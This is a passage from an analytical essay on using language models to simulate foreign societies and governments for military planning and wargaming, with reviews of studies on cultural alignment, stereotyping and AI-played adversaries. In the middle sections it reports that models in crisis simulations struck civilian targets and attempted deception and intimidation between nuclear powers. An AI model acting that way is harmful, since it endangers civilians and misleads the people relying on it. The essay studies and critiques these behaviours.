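| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

A negative change is an improvement. Bielik got closer to all five of its target groups, while Qwen got further from four of its five. Bielik also became much worse at describing Chinese people. Before training, the five groups it described worst were all American. Afterwards they were all Chinese and mostly elderly, and the distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251%. A designer who checked only the average over the 58 other groups would have missed this, because the improvement for Slovaks offset much of the worsening elsewhere and the overall change was not statistically significant.

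Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as evidence that it learned something general about how these Americans answer, since the training questions were not about religion. They also give a simpler explanation, that the adapter pushed answers upwards for every group, which helped with religious populations and hurt with a secular one. The worse results for the Chinese groups support this explanation. The experiment used one question and models far smaller than those a navy would probably buy, so the percentages may not hold for other questions or larger models.

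An assistant that kept its Iranian and Chinese frameworks in one model could have the same problem, and improving the Iranian framework might worsen the Chinese one without anyone noticing. A designer could train a separate adapter for each country and switch between them. OpinionGPT, an earlier system that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, has eleven adapters on one base model, each for a different region, political leaning, sex or age group. Using separate adapters comes close to what Robinson expected, which was that organisations with different ethical frameworks would need distinct systems.

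### Training on differences between people

*ACE-Align*, a method from January 2026, aims to teach a model how people within a country differ. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe each person by country and up to four characteristics: sex, education, marital status, and urban or rural residence. They then change one characteristic, for instance by moving a married, college-educated man in rural Germany to a city, and use the survey to see how answers differ between the two kinds of people. They train the model to change its answers by the same amount when the prompt changes in the same way.

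A model could match the change between town and country and still be wrong about both, so the researchers add a second goal, which ties each profile to its most common survey answer. Someone has to decide how much weight each goal gets.

They tested the method on a small Llama model for 14 countries, including Egypt, India and Russia but not China or Iran. They scored answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means no Wasserstein distance from the survey. With one characteristic in the prompt, the average score rose from 81.25 to 85.87, and Egypt's rose from 72.87 to 85.00. Training on the most common answers alone, the simplest form of fine-tuning on surveys, lowered the average to 80.30, below the untrained model's score.

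The method also gives a precise meaning to some vague complaints about bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a policy is 10 points lower among a country's graduates than among everyone else. If a model's answers put it 25 points lower, they exaggerate a real difference, which is stereotyping. If they put it 2 points lower, they understate the difference, which Luo and colleagues call erasure. If they put it higher, they get the direction wrong. However, a designer can check this only where a survey has reached enough people in each group, and Luo and colleagues required at least ten respondents on each side of a comparison.

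### Prompts that nobody can read

A computer can also search for the prompt. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the model's input. They aimed to match a country's scores on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

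The search begins with seven candidate prompts. The model answers Hofstede's whole questionnaire using each one, and a program calculates the six scores and their average distance from the country's actual scores. The program then mixes and alters the candidates, favouring the better ones, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds.

For four small models and four countries, the search reduced the error in 15 of 16 cases. With one Llama model answering as Saudi Arabia, the average error fell from 37.13 points to 7.74. But the search had optimised those same scores. On the World Values Survey, which the search had not used, examples written by people produced a smaller error than the search did in 9 of the 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

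A soft prompt is tuned to match national averages, so it can succeed without matching the values of any actual person. It is also harder to audit than an ordinary prompt. An Iranian could read and dispute a typed prompt such as "Iranians value martyrdom above survival", but a soft prompt is ten rows of numbers that people can't read. Masoud and colleagues compared the resulting answers for cultural appropriateness, but all three judges were OpenAI models.

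### Text about a nation and text by its people

When a model answers as a member of a group, its answers can be too uniform, and they can resemble what outsiders imagine the group thinks rather than what its members say. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examined both problems with 3,200 participants, 16 American identities and four models from 2023. The identities included Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The study then measured which of these two sets of answers was closer to the models' answers.

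For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see the crowds at the border. Few people with impaired vision would start with that, though a sighted person imagining their view might.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text does name a group, someone outside the group may well have written it. The effect was weak or absent for many combinations of group and question, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

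Their argument also applies to nationalities, though they did not test them. An Iranian writing to other Iranians has little reason to begin with "as an Iranian". That phrase, and "the Iranian regime believes", appear mainly in foreign journalism, think-tank papers and exiles' memoirs. When an American officer types "You are an Iranian official who sees the world through Shi'i ideas of martyrdom", she is writing the way outsiders write about Iran, and the model will tend to continue in that style. The simulated adviser may mention Karbala in every paragraph, even in a memo about flour stocks, which a real Iranian adviser would not do.

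A prompt can instead resemble what insiders write. Wang and colleagues found that giving the model a name, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black Americans than the label "Black man" did. Similarly, the officer could write the prompt in Persian, give the man a name, a ministry and a career, and ask for the memo without describing his beliefs. This would probably help, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on officials, and few real memos from Iran's security council are online for the model to imitate.

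All four models also gave more uniform answers than people did. In 100 answers to a question with five possible positions, the GPT models typically used only three. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way training rewards a model for predicting the more likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicts text does best when its probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare opinions. Later training towards answers that raters prefer probably narrows the range further, and Wang and colleagues suspect this happened with the GPT models. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its opinions were as varied as people's.

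### Moral stereotypes of whole countries

Aliah Zewail and colleagues tested moral stereotyping between nations in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2026. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the team surveyed 90,802 people in 48 countries using a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. They asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and collected 103,680 estimates.

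The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They rated purity too low almost everywhere. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Models from Meta and Google gave similar results, as did a nine-country test in which both people and models used the local language. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models with people in 19 cultural contexts and also found that the models failed to represent the diversity of moral views.

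Prompts that asked a model to predict rather than play a part did best in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, but they do not protect against this error, because the models in the main test were also predicting. If the error extends to Iran, an assistant would tend to underestimate how strongly Iranians would react to a violation of what they hold sacred, and would then recommend provocations that seemed low-risk.

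Some of the gap may come from differences in how people in each country answer questionnaires, but these affect overall scores more than how people rank the foundations. The human sample also came from the internet, and the GPT models, up to GPT-4o, are now old.

### Whether a rough profile is better than none

Defenders of national profiles can concede nearly all of this. They argue that a planner always uses some profile. If she gives the model no nationality, its default answers resemble those of Americans more than those of Iranians or Chinese people. If she ignores the model, she relies on her own picture of Iran, which may be worse. On this argument, a crude profile only needs to be better than these alternatives.

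An AI system built by one state often can represent another state's values. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports that the best models' moral ratings correlate at about 0.90 with World Values Survey answers across 55 countries. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that for countries far from English-speaking norms, models can retrieve a "coarse but directionally useful cultural schema". A planner who asks whether closing the mosques would cause more anger in Jordan or in Britain will get the right answer from a model.

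However, a model that stereotypes countries can still achieve a high correlation. If it doubled every difference between countries, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. A profile can also be worse than none, as Qwen's were for Britain, Canada and the United States. Planners are likely to encounter this problem when they compare similar countries, such as Iran's Gulf neighbours.

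The defence is strongest for large groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that characteristics such as age, sex and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's answers in most subjective tasks. A profile that explains 10% of the variation reduces the typical error in guessing one person's answer by only about 5%, because √0.9 is about 0.95. But the same profile can be very informative about the average of a million people, because individual differences largely cancel out. A national profile might therefore help a planner predict how the Iranian public would react to food ships under American inspection. It would reveal much less about the few men who decide whether to let the ships dock. For them, the planner would do better to give the model their speeches, careers and past decisions.

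## AI systems playing foreign governments in crisis simulations

The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report from January of that year, describes a CIA chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency's analysts have long used spies' reports and public information to write profiles that help predict what leaders will do, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised it as an app that the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply. The officials quoted did not say which model it ran on, or whether anyone had compared a virtual leader's answers with the real leader's later decisions.

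The CIA has disclosed little about the tool since. In an April 2026 speech, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgments, and said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's article on the speech, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), contains nothing about virtual leaders. That summer the director, John Ratcliffe, argued that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*.

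Ellis also wants several suppliers, so that no single company can constrain the CIA. This is sensible procurement, but a virtual leader may behave differently when the agency switches models, because models differ a good deal in how they play the same role.

Other American programmes are closer to Robinson's Ethical Assistant. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several. Defense Llama is a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for planning and for analysing adversaries. Thunderforge gives planners in the Indo-Pacific and European commands software agents that draft plans and test them in wargames. In these games, players take the roles of governments or commanders and respond to a crisis in turns. Britain has tried out training platforms that use language models. China has made AI in military planning a national priority, but far less is public about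 its systems, including whether any of them plays an American president.

Interest in AI wargaming was still growing in autumn 2026. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reported a Marine Corps tournament between humans and AI, and a first conference on AI in wargaming at the Naval War College, where Robinson wrote his proposal.

### An AI Russia in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested ChatGPT in the role of Russia. The human players were fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries, who managed a simulated crisis against the AI adversary.

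In the game's scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by Russia's Northern Fleet has anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The game had five turns, starting with simultaneous opening moves. In each turn, the officers playing NATO members stated their national priorities and then had 30 minutes to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though individual countries could still act. The AI worked from the same scenario and made one decision for Russia each turn. A gamemaster checked its answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

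The designers' prompt used a form of weighted scoring that gave the largest weight to Vladimir Putin's regime and smaller ones to the ministries of defence and foreign affairs, the domestic security service (FSB) and the foreign intelligence service (SVR). A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The weights could also change during play. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if the diplomatic backlash grew.

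When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. Elsewhere in the game it declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and sent unmanned craft to map weak points in undersea cables.

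The officers and four outside Russia specialists then judged the performance. They recognised the pattern of ambiguous pressure just short of war, combining legal claims, economic measures and deniable operations. They also found mistakes. The AI based its safety zone on the 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The AI offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

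The experts' larger complaint was that the simulated Russia was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, and its leader never sent another head of state a menacing personal message. One expert called its behavior logical and measured, though the Kremlin's is not always so. Another said it lacked the repeated games of chicken they expected from Russia.

Most of these gaps correspond to something the designers wrote or left out.

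| What the judges missed | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Putin's personal style | The largest weight for his regime, but nothing on his temperament, triggers or tolerance of risk |
| Sudden, disproportionate moves | A penalty for escalation, and adjustments of only 0.1 |
| Fear of humiliation and concern for status | Nothing |
| Aggressive covert operations | Weights for the FSB and SVR, but none for military intelligence (GRU) |
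| A goal behind the moves | No stated objective |
| Reasons for preferring one move to another | A request for two or three sentences of rationale, but not for the rejected alternatives |
| Corruption, delays and bad information | Nothing, because the designers expected the model to supply them |

Invented numbers show how little an adjustment of 0.1 could do. Suppose Russia is choosing between a measured response to the boarding and a sharp one, such as firing on the Norwegians. Across all the institutions, the measured response starts with 6.0 points of support and the sharp one with 5.4. The defence ministry rates them at 4 and 9, so an extra 0.1 of weight adds 0.4 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Each response then loses the average of its three risks:

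measured: 6.0 + 0.4 − (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4.4

sharp: 5.4 + 0.9 − (9 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3 = 0.3.

NATO's use of force brings the two responses' scores half a point closer, while the penalty pushes them four points apart. The sum deducts nothing for backing down, although the specialists believe that avoiding humiliation often matters more to Russian leaders than material losses. If a foreign designer guessed that public humiliation should take 5 points off the measured response, that one number would lower its score to −0.6, and the simulated Russia would open fire and start a war instead of protesting at the UN.

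ChatGPT received these rules as text and may not have done the arithmetic, so the weights could have been little more than hints about who has influence in Moscow.

### The prompt or the model

Wolfe also blames the model, because she thinks the breadth of their training text makes language models tend to give rationalised, consensus-style answers. One game with one model and one prompt can't separate this tendency from the effect of the penalty. The model was also old, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months before the game. Wolfe calls it "ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean GPT-4, from 2023, or GPT-4o, from 2024.

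Simulations without an escalation penalty help separate the two. Drinkall ran 90 of them with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each run, a single model played six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. All three models attacked civilian targets, a category made up of airports, refugee camps, religious gatherings, hospitals and residential areas. Gemini did so in about a sixth of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in two thirds. Expected deaths per strike on civilian targets or dual-use ones such as bridges and power plants rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

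The family of models that seemed too measured when playing Russia sometimes bombed civilians when given different instructions and options. Drinkall's list of actions may have encouraged this, because half of the 30 were military strikes. But his results make it hard to believe that GPT-4o has a fixed cautious temperament.

In *Shall we play a game?*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, had current models lead two fictional nuclear powers through a series of crises. The models could signal one intention in public and then do something else, and Payne reports that they attempted both deception and intimidation. League and Dawson (2026) also simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They think nobody yet knows what makes these systems escalate.

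The penalty therefore probably explains more of the AI Russia's restraint than the model does. The AI's tidy, bureaucratic manner is more likely to come from the model. The prompt specified a coordinated apparatus acting under Putin, but not the UN-hosted environmental conference that the AI proposed. The judges could not connect the conference to any Russian aim.

Drinkall also tested for regional bias by setting otherwise identical crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no significant difference to how often models attacked civilians. But Gemini struck dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Most other regional differences were too small to distinguish from chance, given only ten runs per model in each region.

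These countries had no names, and their only values came from short role descriptions, such as a state that wants to change the existing order. The results therefore show each model's defaults. If an American team simulated Iran and Israel with LLaMA, both simulated countries might bomb hospitals more readily than they would with Gemini, for reasons unrelated to either country.

### Strategic culture as an input

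Wolfe's main remedy is to describe a state's strategic culture in the prompt, meaning the inherited assumptions about threat, force, status and risk that shape how the state behaves in a crisis. Jack Snyder introduced the term in 1977, in a RAND Corporation study of Soviet nuclear thinking. American strategists had worked out how the two sides might fight a limited nuclear war, but Snyder doubted that Soviet leaders, with their different history and institutions, would act as those strategists expected.

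The specialists who judged the Arctic game said that Russian leaders interpret power through status, hierarchy and visible strength. In their account, these leaders take calculated risks because they expect Western governments to prefer de-escalation. They often read hostility into well-meant Western actions, and they will accept material losses to avoid humiliation. Wolfe suggests turning this account of Russia's strategic culture into variables, such as sensitivity to humiliation, and into larger shifts in the weights, so that a perceived humiliation would sharply raise the AI's tolerance of risk.

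An AI Russia built this way would probably satisfy the same judges, but their approval would mean less. If specialists supply the rule that Russia lashes out when humiliated, seeing the AI do so confirms only that the model followed their rule. Some of their assumptions might also be wrong. If Russia seems volatile partly because outsiders have misread its values, the error Heuer warned about, then a variable for volatility builds that misreading into the model.

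Alastair Iain Johnston objected to scholars who inferred a state's strategic culture from its conduct and then used it to explain the same conduct. For *Cultural Realism* (1995), he read the *Seven Military Classics* and compared them with how the Ming dynasty dealt with the Mongols. He found two sets of ideas. In one, expressed in the language of Confucius and Mencius, accommodation was preferable and force was a last resort. In the other, offensive force was preferable whenever China was strong enough, and Johnston concluded that this set had guided Ming policy. If he is right, an AI system that played China on the basis of Mencius would predict the court's speeches better than its military campaigns.

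Other scholars interpret the same history differently, and today's Politburo is not much like the Ming court. An engineer who puts a paragraph on "Chinese strategic culture" in a prompt still takes a side in this dispute, and the officers who play against the AI system will not know which side.

### When a character description changes nothing

Describing a leader's temperament in the prompt helps only if the model acts on the description. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) found that the models they tested did not act on descriptions of character.

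Lamparth and colleagues wrote a crisis set in 2026 that resembles Robinson's invented disaster. A US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and players act as presidential advisers. On the first move, they recommend rules for firing, including whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it has misfired and hit Chinese crews. The advisers must then plan what to do next. The expanded version of the study had 214 national security experts in 48 teams and three OpenAI models, while the conference paper had 107 experts in 21 teams and two models.

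The models simulated whole teams of six, including their discussions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. The researchers also described every team member as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. With all three models, they found no statistically significant difference in what the teams did.

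The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. They made short statements and endorsed one another in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". An AI version of Iran's security council that behaved this way would omit the quarrel over whether anyone has the authority to make a concession, which is what an American planner most needs to hear.

Instructions about priorities affected behaviour, though not always as expected. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. A designer could state a country's values correctly and still push its simulated government towards conduct those values were meant to prevent.

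All the players, human and AI, took the American side, and the researchers scripted China's behaviour, so the study doesn't test how well a model can play Beijing. The pacifist result is still discouraging, because a model that fails to play an extreme character on the American side, which its training text describes in great detail, may also fail to play a subtler Chinese one. But the models are now several generations old, and a single model had to play all six advisers at once. A current model playing one leader from a long profile might do much better.

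The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, is relying on that possibility. Its simulation platform, *ARENA*, launched in October 2026, builds each leader from a five-layer psychological profile based on political psychologists' ratings, an input the Arctic game lacked. Because these experts assess leaders from outside, the platform's virtual Putin represents their opinions of him.

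### American students playing China

Researchers usually compare simulated governments with whatever human players they can find. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used students at American universities who had already played four crisis exercises. The exercises covered the Middle East, the Arctic, a confrontation over trade and Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from fixed lists. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-Plus, then chose from the same lists.

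The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By that standard, the models' agreement with the students in the second round was no better than chance.

The prompt could explain much of the decline. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The published prompt calls for both rounds in one answer, so the models may have planned their second move without knowing the results of the first.

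Solopova and colleagues also found that all six models justified their choices in cooperative terms, with little adversarial reasoning. The prompt may again have contributed, because it cast each model as an experienced analyst at a big global think tank who decided for every government in turn, including China's and Russia's. A think-tank analyst explaining a Chinese move will tend to write about stability and risk. The classification is also rather generous, because the most common label, "strategic stability and de-escalation", covers deterrence and the balance of power as well as restraint. Despite these justifications, every model's actions became significantly more severe in the second round.

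Even perfect agreement with the students' choices for China would have been hard to interpret, because the model would have reproduced what American students think China would do. Qwen, the Chinese model, matched the students on only 32% of first-round choices. Grok, an American model, matched them even less, so Qwen's low agreement is not clear evidence of a more Chinese perspective.

The name of a country changes what models recommend. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 400 foreign policy scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", then substituted real countries. In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time when it had to choose between escalating and not, and a small Llama model did so about 45% of the time. Both were more likely to recommend escalation when advising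 France or Britain than when advising the other countries shown.

The models may have learned that France and Britain have used force abroad fairly often, or they may have picked up a less justified association from the training text. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tests how models advise a country, which is a different task from playing one.

Iranian experts do not appear to have judged an AI Iran in any published simulation, nor Chinese experts an AI China. In the Middle East exercise that Solopova and colleagues used, Iran was a background actor whose moves the instructors had fixed in advance. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a bargaining game over Greenland in three languages, including Chinese, but had no human players for comparison. The Arctic game came closest to providing an informed judgment, though Wolfe describes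 the experts' assessment as a substitute for having actual Russians.

A language model learns about Russia partly from books and articles by foreign specialists. If other specialists who know the same work find the model's portrayal of Russia realistic, the model may have got Russia right, or it may have repeated the specialists' shared picture of it. A retired Russian diplomat would be more likely to notice if that picture was wrong.

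### Whether the adversary has to be accurate

People who run wargames seldom claim to predict events. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent can raise some of those things, and on this view an AI playing Russia only needs to make the other players consider possibilities they would have missed.

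In the Arctic game, the AI invented a legal basis for its safety zone, and the officers had to work out how to rebut a false but plausible claim. The staged footage and the protest at the UN divided the officers, some of whom wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the public argument. NATO is better off discovering such a division in a game than during a crisis, even if the real Kremlin would have acted differently. Human red teams, who normally play the adversary, are expensive and have their own biases, so the realistic alternative to using an AI is often a worse game or no game at all.

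But the benefit depends on surprise, and models may be bad at surprising people. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. If models do tend towards typical, well-reasoned moves, they will mostly propose what a competent staff has already considered.

Accuracy starts to matter when someone uses the game to rule a possibility out. If the AI's moves lead an officer to think about undersea cables for the first time, the officer benefits even if the moves are inaccurate. But an officer who discounts nuclear threats because the AI's Russia made none in five turns has been misled by an escalation penalty. Omissions like this are harder to catch than errors. The Latvian attaché could correct a false claim about a convention because the AI had stated it. The specialists noticed the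 lack of nuclear threats only because they expected them, and a team that knew Russia less well would not have noticed.

Accuracy also matters when people count the outcomes of simulations. The first study with ARENA had seven simulated leaders, from Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, Britain and NATO, respond to the collapse of a ceasefire in Ukraine. It combined four ways the ceasefire could break down with four outside shocks and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 160 runs. HCSS describes ARENA's findings as hypotheses for discussion and says the platform is not a forecasting tool. *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (Willemsen, 2026) presents seven recommendations for NATO and European policymakers from those runs.

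Some advice of this kind, such as preparing for both escalation and de-escalation, would make sense under almost any profile of Putin. But advice that depends on which leader drives a crisis requires accurate profiles. If the profile of Putin understates his fear of humiliation, all 160 runs share that error. More runs would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't correct the error. A hypothetical result such as "Russia backed down in 120 of 160 runs" would therefore look like a lot of evidence, even though every run relied on the same opinion of Putin.

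Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues for a much stricter rule, that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. Without one, he would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. This seems too strict for a seminar that only collects ideas. But one of the dangers he names, "decision laundering", is easy to imagine in a headquarters. A staff that already wanted a blockade could rerun the simulation until the AI playing Iran gave way, then present the result as analysis.

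As officials have described it, the CIA's chatbot has fewer safeguards than a wargame. An analyst can question a virtual leader alone, with no gamemaster or Latvian attaché present, and the leader answers fluently in the first person. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) describes the core of an analyst's work as forming hypotheses, weighing competing interpretations and bringing out dissent. She thinks AI cannot do this. Part of her evidence is that chatbots say so when asked, which proves very little, but her description of the job is useful for judging the tool. A virtual leader helps if it gives the analyst another hypothesis to check against the intelligence, and does harm if the analyst accepts its answer and stops checking.

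A planner might ask an AI system playing Iran's security council whether it would let in food ships under American inspection. If the system refuses for a reason she had not considered, she can take that reason to someone who knows Iran, and the exercise was worthwhile even if the real council would have agreed. But if it accepts and she sends the ships with a smaller escort as a result, she has treated the simulation as a forecast, and the sailors' safety depends on its accuracy.

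## Testing and correcting a model of another society

Before a planner relies on a simulated Iranian council's answers about food ships, someone has to check the simulation against more than its fluency. Robinson proposed testing systems against history, in open competitions to explain what leaders decided in earlier wars. The more conflicts a system could explain, he thought, the more commanders could trust it. This suits the purpose-built software he had in mind, but a language model's training data already includes how the wars ended. If a tester asks the model whether Khomeini will accept a ceasefire in July 1988, it can repeat the answer along with decades of commentary on his reasons.

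### Decisions the model has not seen

A fair test of prediction must use decisions that were made after the model's training text ends or that don't appear in it. A team could seal the model's forecasts of what Tehran will do and score them a month later against what Tehran did, so the score would not depend on anyone's opinion of Iran.

How much a model's correct predictions show about its grasp of another society depends on which decisions the team tests. While Iran keeps the Strait of Hormuz closed, a program that always answers "closed" will be right every week. The team should therefore compare the model with simple rules like this one, and count only decisions on which informed people disagreed beforehand. There may not be many. Suppose there are 20 in a year and the model gets 14 right. A rule that is right 60% of the time would do at least as well in about one year out of four, so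 the result would be only weak evidence that the model predicts better than the rule.

Some of a strategist's most important forecasts can never be checked. She might ask what Iran would do if the navy let fuel through, but if the navy then stops the fuel, nobody finds out whether the answer was right. Even a correct forecast doesn't establish why the other state acted as it did.

### Whether Iranians recognise the reasons

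A team can test an explanation by showing it to Iranians and asking whether they would give the same reasons in the same order. Iranian readers would quickly notice a mistranslated word or out-of-place preaching in a memo about flour.

However, people may reject an accurate account because it is unflattering. Robinson's assistant lists motives for invading Iraq that Robinson thinks are correct, but few officials in the Bush administration would have accepted them. An Iranian official could likewise be sure that a correct account of his government's motives was slander.

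People may also accept an inaccurate account because it sounds typical. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) reports that people rated a model's imitations of public figures as more authentic than the answers those figures gave in debates. The difference was small when people saw both answers side by side. Some of the gap probably arose because transcribed speech is less polished than a model's writing. But an imitation can also seem authentic because it matches what the public already believes about a person, and a national stereotype would seem authentic for the same reason to any judge who shared it.

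Testers can check a model's reasons indirectly by asking whether a people's values explain its decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions in moral dilemmas with the values that native speakers of each language reported, and found only scattered and inconsistent associations. A model may therefore reach a verdict that Iranians accept without basing it on their values.

### The ideological Turing test

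It is harder to satisfy judges with a plausible account if they have to pick out an impostor. In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals could state conservative arguments, but conservatives could not state liberal ones. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, replied that this could be measured, in a post reprinted on Bet On It as *The Ideological Turing Test*. He proposed that he, a libertarian, join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test with libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

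Caplan's ideological Turing test is named after Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. Caplan's version tests whether someone can state a view the way its supporters would, even though they reject it. This is close to the difference between representing a view and endorsing it.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin tried the ideological Turing test soon afterwards by writing as a liberal, and most of the readers who responded thought he had failed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he partly blames the fact that readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. He also thinks he left out much of the aggressive rhetoric. To test an AI system this way, a tester would have to hide which answers the system wrote, and the system would have to get the tone right as well as the argument.

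To test an Ethical Assistant, former Iranian officials could question the model and several of their old colleagues in Persian about a crisis that none of them had considered. This test is closer than the others to the job of advising, because the model has to apply a way of reasoning to a new case. Caplan's condition that the contestants come from the same field matters here too, because a model that can pass as an Iranian student may not be able to pass as a member of the security council.

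Passing would also prove less than it seems to. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes Turing's test as measuring whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, since Finnish makes up little of the training text and everyday speech differs from the written language. Each of 36 judges questioned a person and the model. In the end, 17 judges correctly identified which was which, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

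The Finnish judges did badly when they relied on their knowledge of their own language. In 23 assessments, they cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and only 2 of the 23 were correct. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model had mastered the slang and the facts but was unconvincing about fear. The Finnish sample was so small that the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. The test still shows that the result depends on what judges believe about AI and on what they know about their own society.

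The Finnish model's instructions, which the researchers had asked it to write itself, also allowed it to forget details and answer evasively. An adviser who did this during a blockade might pass as human but give useless advice, so judges would have to rate the advice as well as guess who gave it. Testers would also have to check that the system stopped reasoning as an Iranian when the exercise ended, for example by asking it to answer the same questions in the role of an American adviser before and after the exercise.

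### Manners as a test case

Nobody appears to have published such a test of Iranian thinking about war, but Persian speakers have written several about Iranian customs. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on *taarof*, the Persian code of ritual politeness. If an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", he does not usually mean the ride is free, and the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

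The researchers, who work in Canada and the United States, took 30 kinds of taarof from 15 published sources and wrote role-play scenarios around them. GPT-4 produced variations, and five native speakers reviewed the full set of 450. Taarof was expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. GPT-4 marked the answers against the expected behaviour, and its marks matched those of human markers on 94% of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native speakers, a third were heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language, and a third were not Iranian.

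| Who answered | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

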